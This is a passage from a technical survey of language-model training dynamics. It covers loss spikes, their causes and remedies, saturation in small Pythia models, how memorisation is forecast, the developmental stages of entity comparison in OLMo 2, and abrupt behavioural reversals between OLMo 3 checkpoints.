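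The cosine schedule is another reason to doubt that a falling learning rate explains why K2-V2's spikes became less frequent. Spikes were especially frequent in the first 20% of training, but the learning rate was still about 90% of its peak at the 20% mark and about 65% at the 40% mark. Either spikes are very sensitive to small reductions in the learning rate, or something else about early training makes them more likely. The second possibility would also explain why 67% of the 36B model's spike episodes came early even though its learning rate never fell. That model had only 33 episodes in total, however, so this evidence is limited.

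The comparison also depends on how episodes are counted, because a run that resumes and spikes again at the same step adds a new episode. The repeated failures near steps 199,538 and 200,520 came 95% of the way through the 375B model's first part, so they make its spikes look more evenly spread. If 40 of its late episodes were repeats, excluding them would raise the early share from 49% to about 58%.

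Mid-training in the 375B model seems to support the learning-rate explanation. Its 57,000 steps had only 12 episodes on the accepted path and three rollbacks, and ten of the episodes barely crossed the threshold. But the learning rate returned to its peak at the start of this period before falling to a tenth of that value, and the data and the length of the texts also changed. A better test would be to continue one checkpoint from the middle of pretraining several times on the same data, with a constant learning rate in half of the runs and a falling rate in the others.

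### How little the gradient norm warns

The gradient norm, or length of the gradient, could be a warning signal for loss spikes. Walsh and colleagues found that sharp jumps in the norm often came before spikes in OLMo-0424, the predecessor of OLMo 2. The norm also grew slowly over the run, and spikes became more frequent as it grew.

K2-Horizon's developers measured how far ahead jumps in the gradient norm predict a loss spike. They modelled the chance that a spike would begin at each step of the 375B run, accounting for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first part of pretraining and 1.8 in the second. Anything that happened 11 to 100 steps earlier added no measurable information.

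Even the ten-step signal is weak in practice. The first part had 267 episodes over 210,000 steps, about one every 800 steps. Multiplying those odds by 1.9 gives only about a one in 400 chance at any given step. The developers add that the rise may already be part of the spike. A slowly growing norm may still show that a whole run is becoming less stable, as in OLMo-0424, but it does not indicate when the next spike will come.

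### Changes to data and architecture in OLMo 2

Ai2 set out to remove the causes of spikes before training OLMo 2. When Walsh and colleagues examined the batches in which OLMo-0424 had spiked, they found many texts with long repeated sequences. A sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. Some of these sequences also appeared in batches without a spike. This is further evidence that data can trigger a spike but isn't sufficient to cause one on its own.

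Ai2 removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times in a row, and the training program ignored any such passages that remained. In a direct comparison, ignoring these passages eliminated many of the jumps in the gradient norm but did not stop the norm's slow growth.

The researchers then turned to the network. They measured its stability with a spike score, the percentage of steps at which a quantity lies at least seven standard deviations from its average over the last 1,000 steps. (A large spike inflates the standard deviation for a while, so this score can miss another one close behind it. The median-based score is less prone to this.)

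| Change | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| Draw all initial weights from the same distribution | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Normalise the output of each attention and feed-forward block instead of its input, and also normalise queries and keys | 0.108 | 0.069 |
| Stop applying weight decay to the embeddings | 0.16 | 0.092 |

The first two rows are scores for the gradient norm. A score of 0.40 means the norm jumped at four steps in every thousand. The rows have different starting points because they come from separate experiments, so they don't show which change helped most. To test the new initial weights, for example, Walsh and colleagues shortened the warm-up to make the old design spike quickly. The new design had no loss spikes in this test, although it learned slightly more slowly.

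OLMo-0424 gave later layers smaller initial weights, while OLMo 2 uses a standard deviation of 0.02 everywhere. To see why this helped, the researchers measured how much signals grow or shrink on their way through an untrained network:

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{n_{\text{layers}}}\,\log\frac{\lVert v'\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *v* is the average activation or gradient at the first layer and *v′* is the average at the last. When λ is zero, the size stays the same, but a λ of only 0.1 per layer would multiply it by about 25 over 32 layers. The new initial weights kept λ closer to zero at every width tested.

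The OLMo 2 loss curve is much smoother than that of OLMo-0424. Ai2 combined these changes with several others and also used different training data, so the comparison supports the package as a whole but can't show the effect of any one part.

### Small embeddings and large gradients

Takase and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the scale of the embeddings matters. Each block in a transformer normalises its input, computes a result and adds it to the unnormalised input. To normalise a vector, the network divides it by its spread. If the spread is tiny, this division greatly magnifies both small changes in the vector and the gradients passing back through it.

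For a feed-forward block, they show that the gradient can grow by a factor of at most

$$1+\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{d_{\text{ffn}}}\right)^2$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the block's two weight matrices, σₓ is that of its input, *d* is the width of the model and *d*_ffn is the width inside the block. Take a model with 24 layers, a width of 2,560 and blocks four times as wide, with a common choice of initial weights. Its embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.0125. In the first layers, where the input is still close to the embeddings, the limit is about 43 per block. Multiplying the embeddings by the square root of the width, as the original transformer did, raises their standard deviation to 0.63 and lowers the limit to about 1.8.

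Takase and colleagues concluded that stable training needs embeddings with a standard deviation close to 1 and small initial weights within the blocks. They tested this on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With the usual settings, the larger model's loss spiked early and exploded at about step 13,000. Rescaling or normalising the embeddings prevented the spikes. BLOOM's remedy fits the theory because normalised embeddings have the recommended scale.

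The formula gives an upper limit for an idealised network at the start of training, so it does not predict when a spike will happen or explain one that comes late in a run. Walsh and colleagues tried all the remedies for OLMo 2 and found that they affected the speed of learning, so they instead kept the embeddings from shrinking by no longer applying weight decay to them.

### Rounding errors in the readout

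Chen and colleagues looked for causes in the readout, at the other end of the network. They provoked spikes by training models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at unusually high learning rates, and found two kinds of spike that need separate explanations.

In a fast spike, the loss rises suddenly and then recovers. In a 162M model, a few tokens with extreme losses accounted for most of each spike. In one example, the text contained the word "Commandery", but after "The Command" the model was almost certain that the next token was "ible", so the actual ending had a loss of 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma and keeping the same target reduced the loss to 12.7.

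Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping whole batches and restoring an earlier optimiser state only delayed the next spike. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute these spikes to the state of the weights and the optimiser as well as the data. A small architectural change, giving each normalisation layer adjustable scaling weights, worked better and largely removed the fast spikes in all five pairs of runs with matching seeds.

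The second kind, called a time-bomb spike, appears late in training, and the loss does not recover. Two 404M models had almost the same loss for most of a 96-billion-token run. Then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise and kept rising.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. The Adam optimiser tends to push the average logit away from zero over time, which would be harmless with exact arithmetic. But most training uses a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which is less precise for larger numbers. With logits of 0 and 1.5, for example, the second token is 4.5 times as probable as the first. If both logits rise by 800, bfloat16 rounds them both to 800, and the tokens become equally probable.

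To test this, Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the readout in 28M models. Models that used 16-bit numbers throughout the readout failed first, and those that stored the weights in 32 bits but calculated in 16 failed later. With 32 bits throughout, all five runs remained stable. Rounding errors grew sharply before each failure. This is good causal evidence because only the precision changed.

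The same experiments help to explain a common safeguard called z-loss, which adds a penalty to the loss when the logits drift away from zero:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{total}}=\text{loss}+10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2,\qquad Z=\sum_i e^{\ell_i}$$

Here ℓ stands for the logits. Google introduced this penalty for PaLM, and OLMo 2 uses it too. Chen and colleagues report that removing z-loss substantially worsened results in Marin, an open project that publishes its training experiments. In the 28M models, z-loss kept rounding errors small and prevented the late failures. Subtracting the average from the readout's rows after each step did the same, as did training the readout with a simpler optimiser.

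Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spikes caused by high learning rates may differ from those in larger, ordinary runs. Most of the spikes in K2-Horizon were brief, so the explanation for late, permanent failures may not apply to them.

Other triggers are unrelated to the readout. In *COPUS*, spikes followed increases in batch size. The learning rate rose with the batch size, but Adam's running average of squared gradients still reflected the earlier batches, so the updates were too large for a few steps.

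### Developmental stage or accident

A spike that marks a stage of development should appear at a similar point in comparable runs, and a model that avoids it should develop differently. The small bump in the loss when induction heads form meets the first condition, since it recurred across the models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Most of the spikes in K2-Horizon meet neither condition. Models with 30 to 403 spike episodes on their accepted paths followed almost the same loss curve once the developers scaled each curve by its final value. After several spikes in the 375B model, the developers retrained from an earlier checkpoint, and training continued without those spikes.

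Many spikes also have little lasting effect on loss. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes models trained on text and biological sequences whose loss spiked several times and recovered without intervention. Their loss on unseen data was about the same before and after each prominent spike. The test measured only loss, so the models may still have changed internally.

Even an accidental loss spike can have lasting effects. The two PolyPythias runs with spikes ended with lower accuracy than the others. The chemistry model in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) did not recover from its spikes with further training. Its developers could not trace the spikes to particular data, but they prevented them by normalising the inputs to each block and making Adam respond faster to changes in the size of the gradients.

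A spike could also move a model to a different kind of solution. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this in a model with only two parameters. When the loss curves too steeply, each update overshoots the lowest point by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.95, this happens where the curvature is above 2/0.95, or about 2.11. The loss rises tenfold in two steps, and the model then settles where the curvature is 2.01, just low enough for stable training. Whether spikes in large models work this way is unknown. Researchers could begin to test this by comparing the curvature at checkpoints before and after each of K2-65B's two malignant spikes.

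Abilities can also change sharply without a loss spike. During mid-training, the K2-Horizon 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next one evaluated, with no corresponding spike in the loss.

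## What small models show and what they miss

Most checkpoint studies use small models, which take little compute to run and are the only ones with many public seeds. Pythia models from 14M to 410M parameters develop in much the same way. Over a wider range of sizes, some abilities appear only in large models, while some late declines appear only in small models and others only in large ones.

### Saturation in small Pythia models

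The smallest Pythia models get worse late in training, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the Pile. In models up to 410M parameters, the loss eventually began to rise, even though this was the kind of text they were training on. Test scores fell too. These are the accuracies of Pythia 160M at the checkpoint with the lowest loss and at the end:

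| Test | Lowest-loss checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| StoryCloze | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| LAMBADA | 40.3% | 38.0% |

To estimate how well the small models should have done, Godey and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models of 410M parameters and above. It predicts the loss from the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *T*:

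$$L(N,T)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{T^{\beta}}+E$$

The smaller models' final loss was on average 8% worse than the curve predicted. Their best checkpoints were only about 4% worse, even though they came before the learning rate had finished decaying.

Saturation recurs across runs with different random seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that, across the PolyPythias seeds, accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except 410M. The 410M model's loss on the Pile did rise, so whether it saturates depends on whether we measure accuracy or loss.

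### A narrow hidden state

Small models may run out of capacity, but *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) calls the support for this explanation anecdotal. Godey and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation, the softmax bottleneck. If a hidden state has *d* entries, the logits for all possible contexts form a matrix of rank at most *d*, however large the vocabulary is, so the model can represent only some combinations of predictions.

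In an extreme hypothetical case, the hidden state is a single number *h*, and the readout weights for three tokens are −1, 0 and 1, so the logits are −*h*, 0 and *h*. The third token is the most probable when *h* is positive and the first when *h* is negative, but no value of *h* can make the second token the most probable.

To estimate how many dimensions real text needs, Godey and colleagues built tables of next-token probabilities from five-word sequences. Between 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions were enough to halve the approximation error, but making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000. They also froze several trained models and gave them new readouts of limited rank. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the model's size. Pythia 160M, with 768 dimensions, is below that threshold, and Pythia 410M, with 1,024, is close to it.

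In models with up to 160M parameters, the last layer's hidden states abruptly began to point in similar directions at about the time saturation set in. The readout's singular values had been growing more equal, but then a few suddenly came to dominate.

This shows that a narrow readout limits performance, but not that it causes a late decline, because the width stays the same throughout training. The theory also can't easily explain the 410M model. Its width is just above the threshold and its last layer did not collapse, but its loss still rose.

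Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, shifted the explanation from what a model can represent to how it learns. They proved that two dimensions are enough, in principle, to give the most likely token the right probability. But the gradient at the output has one entry per vocabulary token, and the readout can pass back only as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, this step removed 95% to 99% of the gradient's length.

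They then trained models with 2 billion parameters whose readouts had ranks from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest rank needed about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after 11 billion. However, in OLMo 2 1B the share of the gradient removed stayed nearly constant throughout, so the removal can't by itself explain why a model would start to get worse late in training.

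*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separated the two effects. Halving the rank of only the gradient sent back from the readout raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the readout itself raised it by 0.180, so most of the harm in this experiment came from restricting the predictions. Murugan also notes that the part of the gradient that doesn't pass back still trains the readout. The models had only 2.26 million parameters, so the balance could differ at larger sizes.

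### A 14M model that does not saturate

Kulkarni and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether other small models saturate. They trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia 14M, except that each layer's feed-forward block comes after attention instead of working in parallel with it on the same input, as in Pythia.

Late in training, Pythia 14M's loss rose and the effective rank of its readout fell sharply. Neither happened in the OLMo-style model, which has the same width, so a narrow hidden state can't be enough to cause saturation. Low rank isn't enough either, because another version, trained on 8 billion tokens in small batches, ended with a much lower effective rank without its loss rising.

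Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the parallel design causes saturation, but they did not test this by changing the design in a Pythia model. Until someone does, it is safer to treat saturation as a property of small Pythia models than of small models in general.

Late training can also damage a model while its loss stays stable. Kulkarni and colleagues compressed their finished models by storing the weights with fewer bits. After compression, the 4-million-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens did worse than models of the same size trained on less text.

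### Late declines in larger models

Van der Wal and colleagues also cite *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) as evidence of saturation, but that study instead found that accuracy on five of 12 tasks fell as training continued, and fell more in larger models. It tested eight Pythia models at eight checkpoints, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens.

One of these five tasks asks the model to end a famous quotation with a different word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that has learned the quotation better is more likely to answer "fonder". Another task tests for common misconceptions, which a model can also learn from its training text. Learning more can therefore lower a score, and small models may show little of this effect.

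On a task that requires copying a sentence without correcting its mistakes, only the 12B model, which had been among the best, became less accurate late in training. In a family of Anthropic models, the decline appeared only at 52 billion parameters, not at 13 billion, so the size at which a decline begins may differ between model families. Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so their results don't show how common such declines are.

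### Forecasting memorised text

Small models are also imperfect predictors of what a larger model will memorise. The usual memorisation test for Pythia gives a model 32 tokens from a training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 32.

Pythia's developers used the suite's fixed data order to test whether a passage's position in training affects its chance of being memorised. They found no effect. A Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate, fitted the positions of memorised passages well.

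After about step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to show a correlation between accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions and how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models.

In a separate study in 2023, Biderman and others tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise. Biderman, Khan and colleagues report in a later position paper that partly trained copies of the large model predicted this better than fully trained smaller models. One likely reason is that larger models memorise more, so predictions from a small model leave out passages that only the large one will memorise. But a partly trained copy can't show which of the passages it hasn't yet seen will be memorised. If a passage's position in the training data doesn't affect whether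 it is memorised, about half of the memorised passages that occur only once will come in the second half of training.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for earlier signs in Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B. In Pythia 1B, the loss on passages that the finished model had memorised separated from the loss on other passages by step 256 if they occurred more than five times in the training data, and by step 1,000 if they were rarer. To explain the difference, they split each weight update into parts and calculated how each part changed the loss on a passage:

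$$\text{change in loss}=-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here *Φ* is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the update, and *u* is the part of the update that is subtracted from the weights. A positive cosine means this part lowers the loss.

The cosine for the part caused by the passage itself was typically 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with many copies, 0.25 for rarer memorised ones and 0.18 for the rest. Training on other text tended to raise the loss on the passages with many copies. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model needs to see these passages repeatedly because other training keeps overwriting them. These figures come from simulated updates because Pythia's checkpoints don't include the optimiser's state.

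Measurements of this kind predicted memorisation better than the loss alone, especially early in training and in larger models. But the test used 64 memorised passages and 64 others, and memorised passages are much rarer in practice. If 100 of 10,000 passages will be memorised, and a method classifies 90% of each group correctly, it finds 90 of the 100, a recall of 90%. It also wrongly flags 990 others, so only 90 of its 1,080 warnings are right, a precision of 8%.

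The labels are not completely reliable. A continuation fails the test if even one token changes, and Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the continuations in the published list of memorised passages, probably because of small numerical differences between machines.

### Comparing countries in OLMo 2

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of an ability that only larger models acquire. A typical prompt is "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres and France 0.55 million, but France occurs about three times as often in the training data. A model that picks the more frequently mentioned country, or the one that comes first in the prompt, will wrongly answer "France".

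To tell these strategies apart, Chan and colleagues fitted a regression to the model's choices at each checkpoint:

$$P(\text{choose country 1})=\sigma\Big(b+w_f\log\frac{c_1}{c_2}+w_v\log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\Big)$$

Here *c* is how often each country has appeared so far in training, *v* is its area, and σ turns the sum into a probability. They tested every pair in both orders, so *b* measures the model's preference for one position. They then removed each term in turn and recorded how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices.

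They found that the model's choices followed frequency first, then position and finally area. At the first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, which also covered states, people, films and universities. These included eight of the nine versions where the correct answer is the smaller or earlier item, and the more frequent item is usually wrong. The early choices are therefore unlikely to reflect partial knowledge of the answers.

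In the position stage, the choice often depends only on the order of the options. After 84 billion tokens of training, OLMo 2 32B was asked which of two people was born more recently, with each pair shown in both orders. For 72.5% of pairs, it picked the second name both times.

Frequency and position mattered at all four OLMo 2 sizes, but only the 13B and 32B models learned to compare areas. The 32B model did so after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about a trillion.

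| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy at step 2,000 | At about 400B tokens | At about 1T tokens | End of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 60.9% |
| 7B | 66.8% | 64.2% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| 13B | 68.2% | 61.9% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| 32B | 61.5% | 73.1% | 79.8% | 84.5% |

Accuracy alone would be misleading for the smaller models. The 1B model was more accurate at step 2,000 than at the end of training, probably because countries that people write about more also tend to be larger. The correlation between log frequency and log area is 0.62, so choosing the more frequent country is often right.

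### What sets the stages in a 163M model

Chan and colleagues looked for causes by training 163M models on about a billion tokens of OLMo 2's data, twice over, with three seeds. They replaced a small share of the text with correct examples of the comparison:

| Share of examples | Frequency stage | Position stage | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | peaks at step 200 | lasts until the end | never |
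| 0.1% | peaks at step 200 | short | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | peaks at step 200 | absent | within 1,000 steps |

The frequency stage arose mainly because some countries occur more often than others in ordinary text. It was just as strong without the added examples. When the researchers selected text in which countries occurred about equally often, the stage became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This selection also changed the text's subject matter, which may have affected the results. For birth years, balancing the added examples had more effect than balancing the ordinary text.

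With 1% examples, a model also learned to compare pairs that the examples had left out, so it had not just memorised the answers. A model more than 40 times smaller than OLMo 2 7B can therefore learn the task from enough direct examples, which complicates Chan and colleagues' view that OLMo 2 1B and 7B lack the capacity for it. Those two models may instead be unable to learn it from the few, indirect clues in ordinary text.

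The small models correctly predicted the order of the stages in OLMo 2, but a 163M model trained only on ordinary text would not have revealed the third stage.

### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves out

The best evidence that small models predict larger ones comes from PolyPythias. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven language tasks, including part of speech and sentiment, at five sizes from 14M to 410M. For each pair of sizes, they correlated the probes' results over training. The average correlation was 0.99 for probe scores, 0.98 for how efficiently the hidden states encode the information, and 0.94 for how much the probes' directions change between checkpoints.

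Correlations this high can still hide important differences, because each one combines all the tasks and checkpoints. In this invented example, the scores of two models on two tasks have a correlation of 0.98:

| | Start | Early | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, easy task | 10 | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| Large model, easy task | 10 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Small model, hard task | 10 | 30 | 32 | 28 |
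| Large model, hard task | 10 | 35 | 42 | 50 |

At the end of training, the small model gets worse on both tasks while the large one improves. The correlation is still high because both models improve early and score higher on the same task. In PolyPythias, probe scores also declined more late in training for the smaller models.

The shared training recipe may also contribute, because the learning rate schedule has the same shape at every model size. The probes' directions changed most near the end of warm-up and less afterwards, roughly following the learning rate.

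The tasks also had to be ones that small models can learn at least partly. On four harder benchmarks, including WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, all five sizes did no better than guessing, so their curves agree but don't show when a larger model would improve. The step from 410M to 32B is also a factor of 78, while the whole PolyPythias range covers a factor of 29. The country comparison shows that a new stage can appear between 410M and 32B.

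Even a mechanism that exists at every size can matter less in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied the name task in finished Pythia models. Copy-suppression heads reduced the preference for the correct name by 1.1 logits in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B. When the researchers disabled enough name-copying heads to remove 0.5 logits of support for the correct name, the rest of the 410M network made up for the whole loss. In the 12B, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Testing only the 410M model would therefore have made the circuit look much more robust than it is in the 12B.

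### Delayed or impossible stages

If a stage is missing from a small model, longer training might produce it, or the model might never reach it. The scaling law shows how both could happen. Suppose an ability appears only when the loss falls below 2.25. More training text shrinks only the term *B*/*T*^β, so a model can never get below *E* + *A*/*N*^α. With the constants that Godey and colleagues used for Pythia, this gives:

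| Parameters | Lowest possible loss | Tokens needed to reach 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.42 | never reaches it |
| 7B | 2.14 | 5.9 trillion |
| 13B | 2.08 | 1.1 trillion |
| 32B | 2.00 | 0.3 trillion |

This resembles the results for country areas in OLMo 2, where the 7B model's training stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens. But the threshold of 2.25 was chosen to produce that resemblance, and the constants come from other models and data. The table shows only that a single threshold could delay a stage in the 7B model and prevent it in the 1B model. Continuing the 7B model's pretraining would help test this. Different data could also change the result, as the added examples did for the 163M models.

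*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tracks how far the middle layers of the multilingual BLOOM models represent different languages in a shared way. On its main measure, this sharing never developed in the 560M model and appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in the 1.1B model. The three larger models already had it at their earliest sampled checkpoint, so their checkpoints can't show when or how quickly it developed.

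## Sudden reversals in OLMo 3, and what checkpoint spacing hides

A model can also lose a behaviour and regain it between two checkpoints. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in OLMo 3 32B after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while the model's scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. One reversal lasted less than 40 billion tokens, so a suite with widely spaced checkpoints, such as Apertus, would usually miss it.

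### Subtraction or counting

Wen and colleagues wrote prompts in which a simple pattern leads to one answer and the task leads to another. A short version of one prompt gives "8 − 7 = 1", "1 + 1 = 2" and "192 − 189 = 3", then asks for 68 − 60. A model that subtracts answers 8, while one that continues the count answers 4. The real prompts contain 32 worked examples, so continuing the count gives 33.

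The researchers marked an item correct if the arithmetic answer was more probable than the other answer. They used 494 items and averaged over four random draws of the worked examples. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

The model could still subtract, since its accuracy on ordinary maths problems stayed stable. Both rules fit all 32 examples, so 33 is a reasonable guess for the next line of such a text. The score measures which rule the model follows when the two give different answers.

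Five other tests set up similar conflicts:

| Test | Example | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | "a smile on your face", after reviews labelled with the wrong sentiment | positive | negative |
| Repeated answers | −25 = −41 + *a*, after problems whose answer is always 83 | 83 | 16 |
| Plausibility | "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | false | true |
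| Intuition | a bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more, so the ball costs | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Identity | the name of a person's doctor, after 90 to 102 minor facts about the person | none defined | the real doctor's name |

All six tests showed reversals, and Apertus 8B and 70B had them too. OLMo 3 7B more often kept giving the shallow answer. On one letter-counting test, its score stayed near 0% throughout pretraining.

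The evidence is weaker for the identity test. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the 32B model correctly named Hitler from the minor facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. With only five questions per person, each sampled 200 times, a change on one question could move the score by 20 points.

The reversals may matter for models that developers train further. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two 32B checkpoints on maths, one that had done well on their tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that had done badly (at 4.9 trillion). The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint also better resisted attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer (53% against 21%). The two checkpoints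 were hand-picked, so these results don't show how well the tests would predict the outcome for a typical one.

### Evaluation noise

Chance in the choice of test items can't explain the reversal. With 494 items and a true accuracy of 81%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the score fell by 81 points. A bad draw of examples is also an unlikely explanation, because the score is an average over four draws and would be 0% only if every draw scored about 0%.

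A damaged checkpoint or a fault in the evaluation code could still lower a score. To check for this, Wen and colleagues ran ten common tests in the same way and found that accuracy was stable. They also had another model paraphrase the reviews in the flipped-label test. Scores on the original and paraphrased reviews rose and fell together, which would not happen if the changes were random noise.

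The ten common tests are less useful for showing that reversals are specific to prompts with a conflict. On an easy question, the right answer may be far more probable than the wrong one, so a moderate change in the model's probabilities doesn't change the score. In the conflict tests, the two answers may be nearly tied, and a change of the same size could reverse the model's answers on hundreds of items at once.

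### The choice of metric

Accuracy can make a gradual change look abrupt, because an item switches from wrong to right as soon as the probability of the right answer passes that of the wrong one. But accuracy could not have fallen to zero and recovered if the preference for the arithmetic answer had only grown.

The metric could still exaggerate the size of the change. Suppose the log-odds of the two answers are normally distributed across the 494 items. The mean is then 0.9 standard deviations above zero when accuracy is 81% and about 3 below zero when accuracy is near 0%, so it must move by nearly 4 standard deviations. But if the items are very similar, the standard deviation is small, and this could be a small change in log-odds.

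Wen and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. The reversals remained, so the accuracy threshold alone doesn't explain them. But this difference is also most sensitive when the two answers are nearly tied. If they share all the probability, a change in the log-odds from 1 to −1 moves the difference from 0.46 to −0.46. Plotting the log-odds would show more directly how far the model's preference moved.

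### Optimisation steps and averaging

Large updates can make a network's weights oscillate while the network slowly improves. If this oscillation caused the reversals, a single training step should be enough to change the answers. Wen and colleagues loaded the saved optimiser state, trained for one more step on random pretraining text and measured the answer probabilities again. The change was negligible, even with small batches and a learning rate of 0.01.

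This is good evidence against flickering from one step to the next, but it provides little evidence about slower movement. At 8.4 billion tokens per 1,000 steps, the checkpoints on either side of the fall to 0% are roughly 2,000 steps apart, and many small changes in the same direction could add up between them.

The averaging test is harder to interpret. If checkpoints scatter randomly around a good solution, averaging their weights should bring the model closer to it. For the counting tests, Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints, which reduced the reversals but did not remove them. They take this as evidence that the reversals are not ordinary optimisation noise. But noise could also produce a partial improvement, because averaging five independent fluctuations only shrinks their spread to 1/√5, or 45%, of its original size. Averaging 20 or 50 checkpoints would be a better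 test, as long as the model did not change too much over that period.

### Competition for capacity as a hypothesis

Wen and colleagues propose that simple circuits learned early compete with more general ones for a model's limited capacity. Which circuits win would then depend on the text in each stretch of training. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not trace any circuits through a reversal.

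Their best evidence is an experiment with the training data. They continued pretraining an intermediate 32B checkpoint on three selections of text and tested it on the arithmetic prompt. With random text, the model kept reversing. With text from parts of the original run that had favoured either counting or arithmetic, it settled on whichever pattern those parts had favoured. The choice of text can therefore steer this behaviour, at least on one test in a small experiment. The result would also fit an explanation that involves no shortage of capacity, in which the model retains both rules throughout and recent text shifts the balance between them.

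It is also unclear how ordinary pretraining text could have such an effect, since Ai2 shuffled it. If documents average 2,000 tokens, a stretch of 20 billion tokens contains ten million of them. If 1% of all documents are of some relevant kind, each stretch should contain about 100,000 of that kind, and shuffling would rarely change this number by more than 1%. Either a tiny difference in the mix is enough, or the effect depends on a few unusual documents or on their order.

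Comparisons across model sizes give the hypothesis mixed support. At the same number of tokens, the 32B model chose the intended answer more often than the 7B, as predicted. But larger models use more computation per token, and when Wen and colleagues compared the models at equal computation, the larger ones had no advantage.

The same checkpoint can also be in different modes on different tests. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on sentiment and topic tests were almost uncorrelated. Wen and colleagues looked for an internal sign of the reversals in measures such as effective rank. When they chose the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with performance were 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers treated the same way reached 0.4.

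A more direct test would track the successor heads, which make the next item in a series a more likely output, across the checkpoints around 2.19 trillion tokens. If the hypothesis is right, their influence on the answer should rise as the arithmetic circuit's influence falls.

### The chance of catching a short event

Wen and colleagues could see the reversal at 2.19 trillion tokens only because OLMo 3 has many checkpoints. Suppose that checkpoints lie *d* tokens apart and that an event of width *w* begins at a random point between two of them. A checkpoint falls inside the event only if the event begins less than *w* before it, so

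$$P(\text{caught})=\min\left(1,\ \frac{w}{d}\right)$$

The first public checkpoint of Apertus 8B comes at about 210 billion tokens. If later checkpoints are the same distance apart, the chance that one falls within a reversal lasting 40 billion tokens is 40/210, or 19%. The chance is at most 19% for a reversal like the one in OLMo 3 32B, because its low period began after the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens and ended before the one at 2.21 trillion. The real gaps may be wider. In an earlier online version of *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen and colleagues count just over 40 public Apertus checkpoints, compared with hundreds for OLMo 3. Forty checkpoints over 15 trillion tokens would be 375 billion apart on average, which lowers the chance to 11%.

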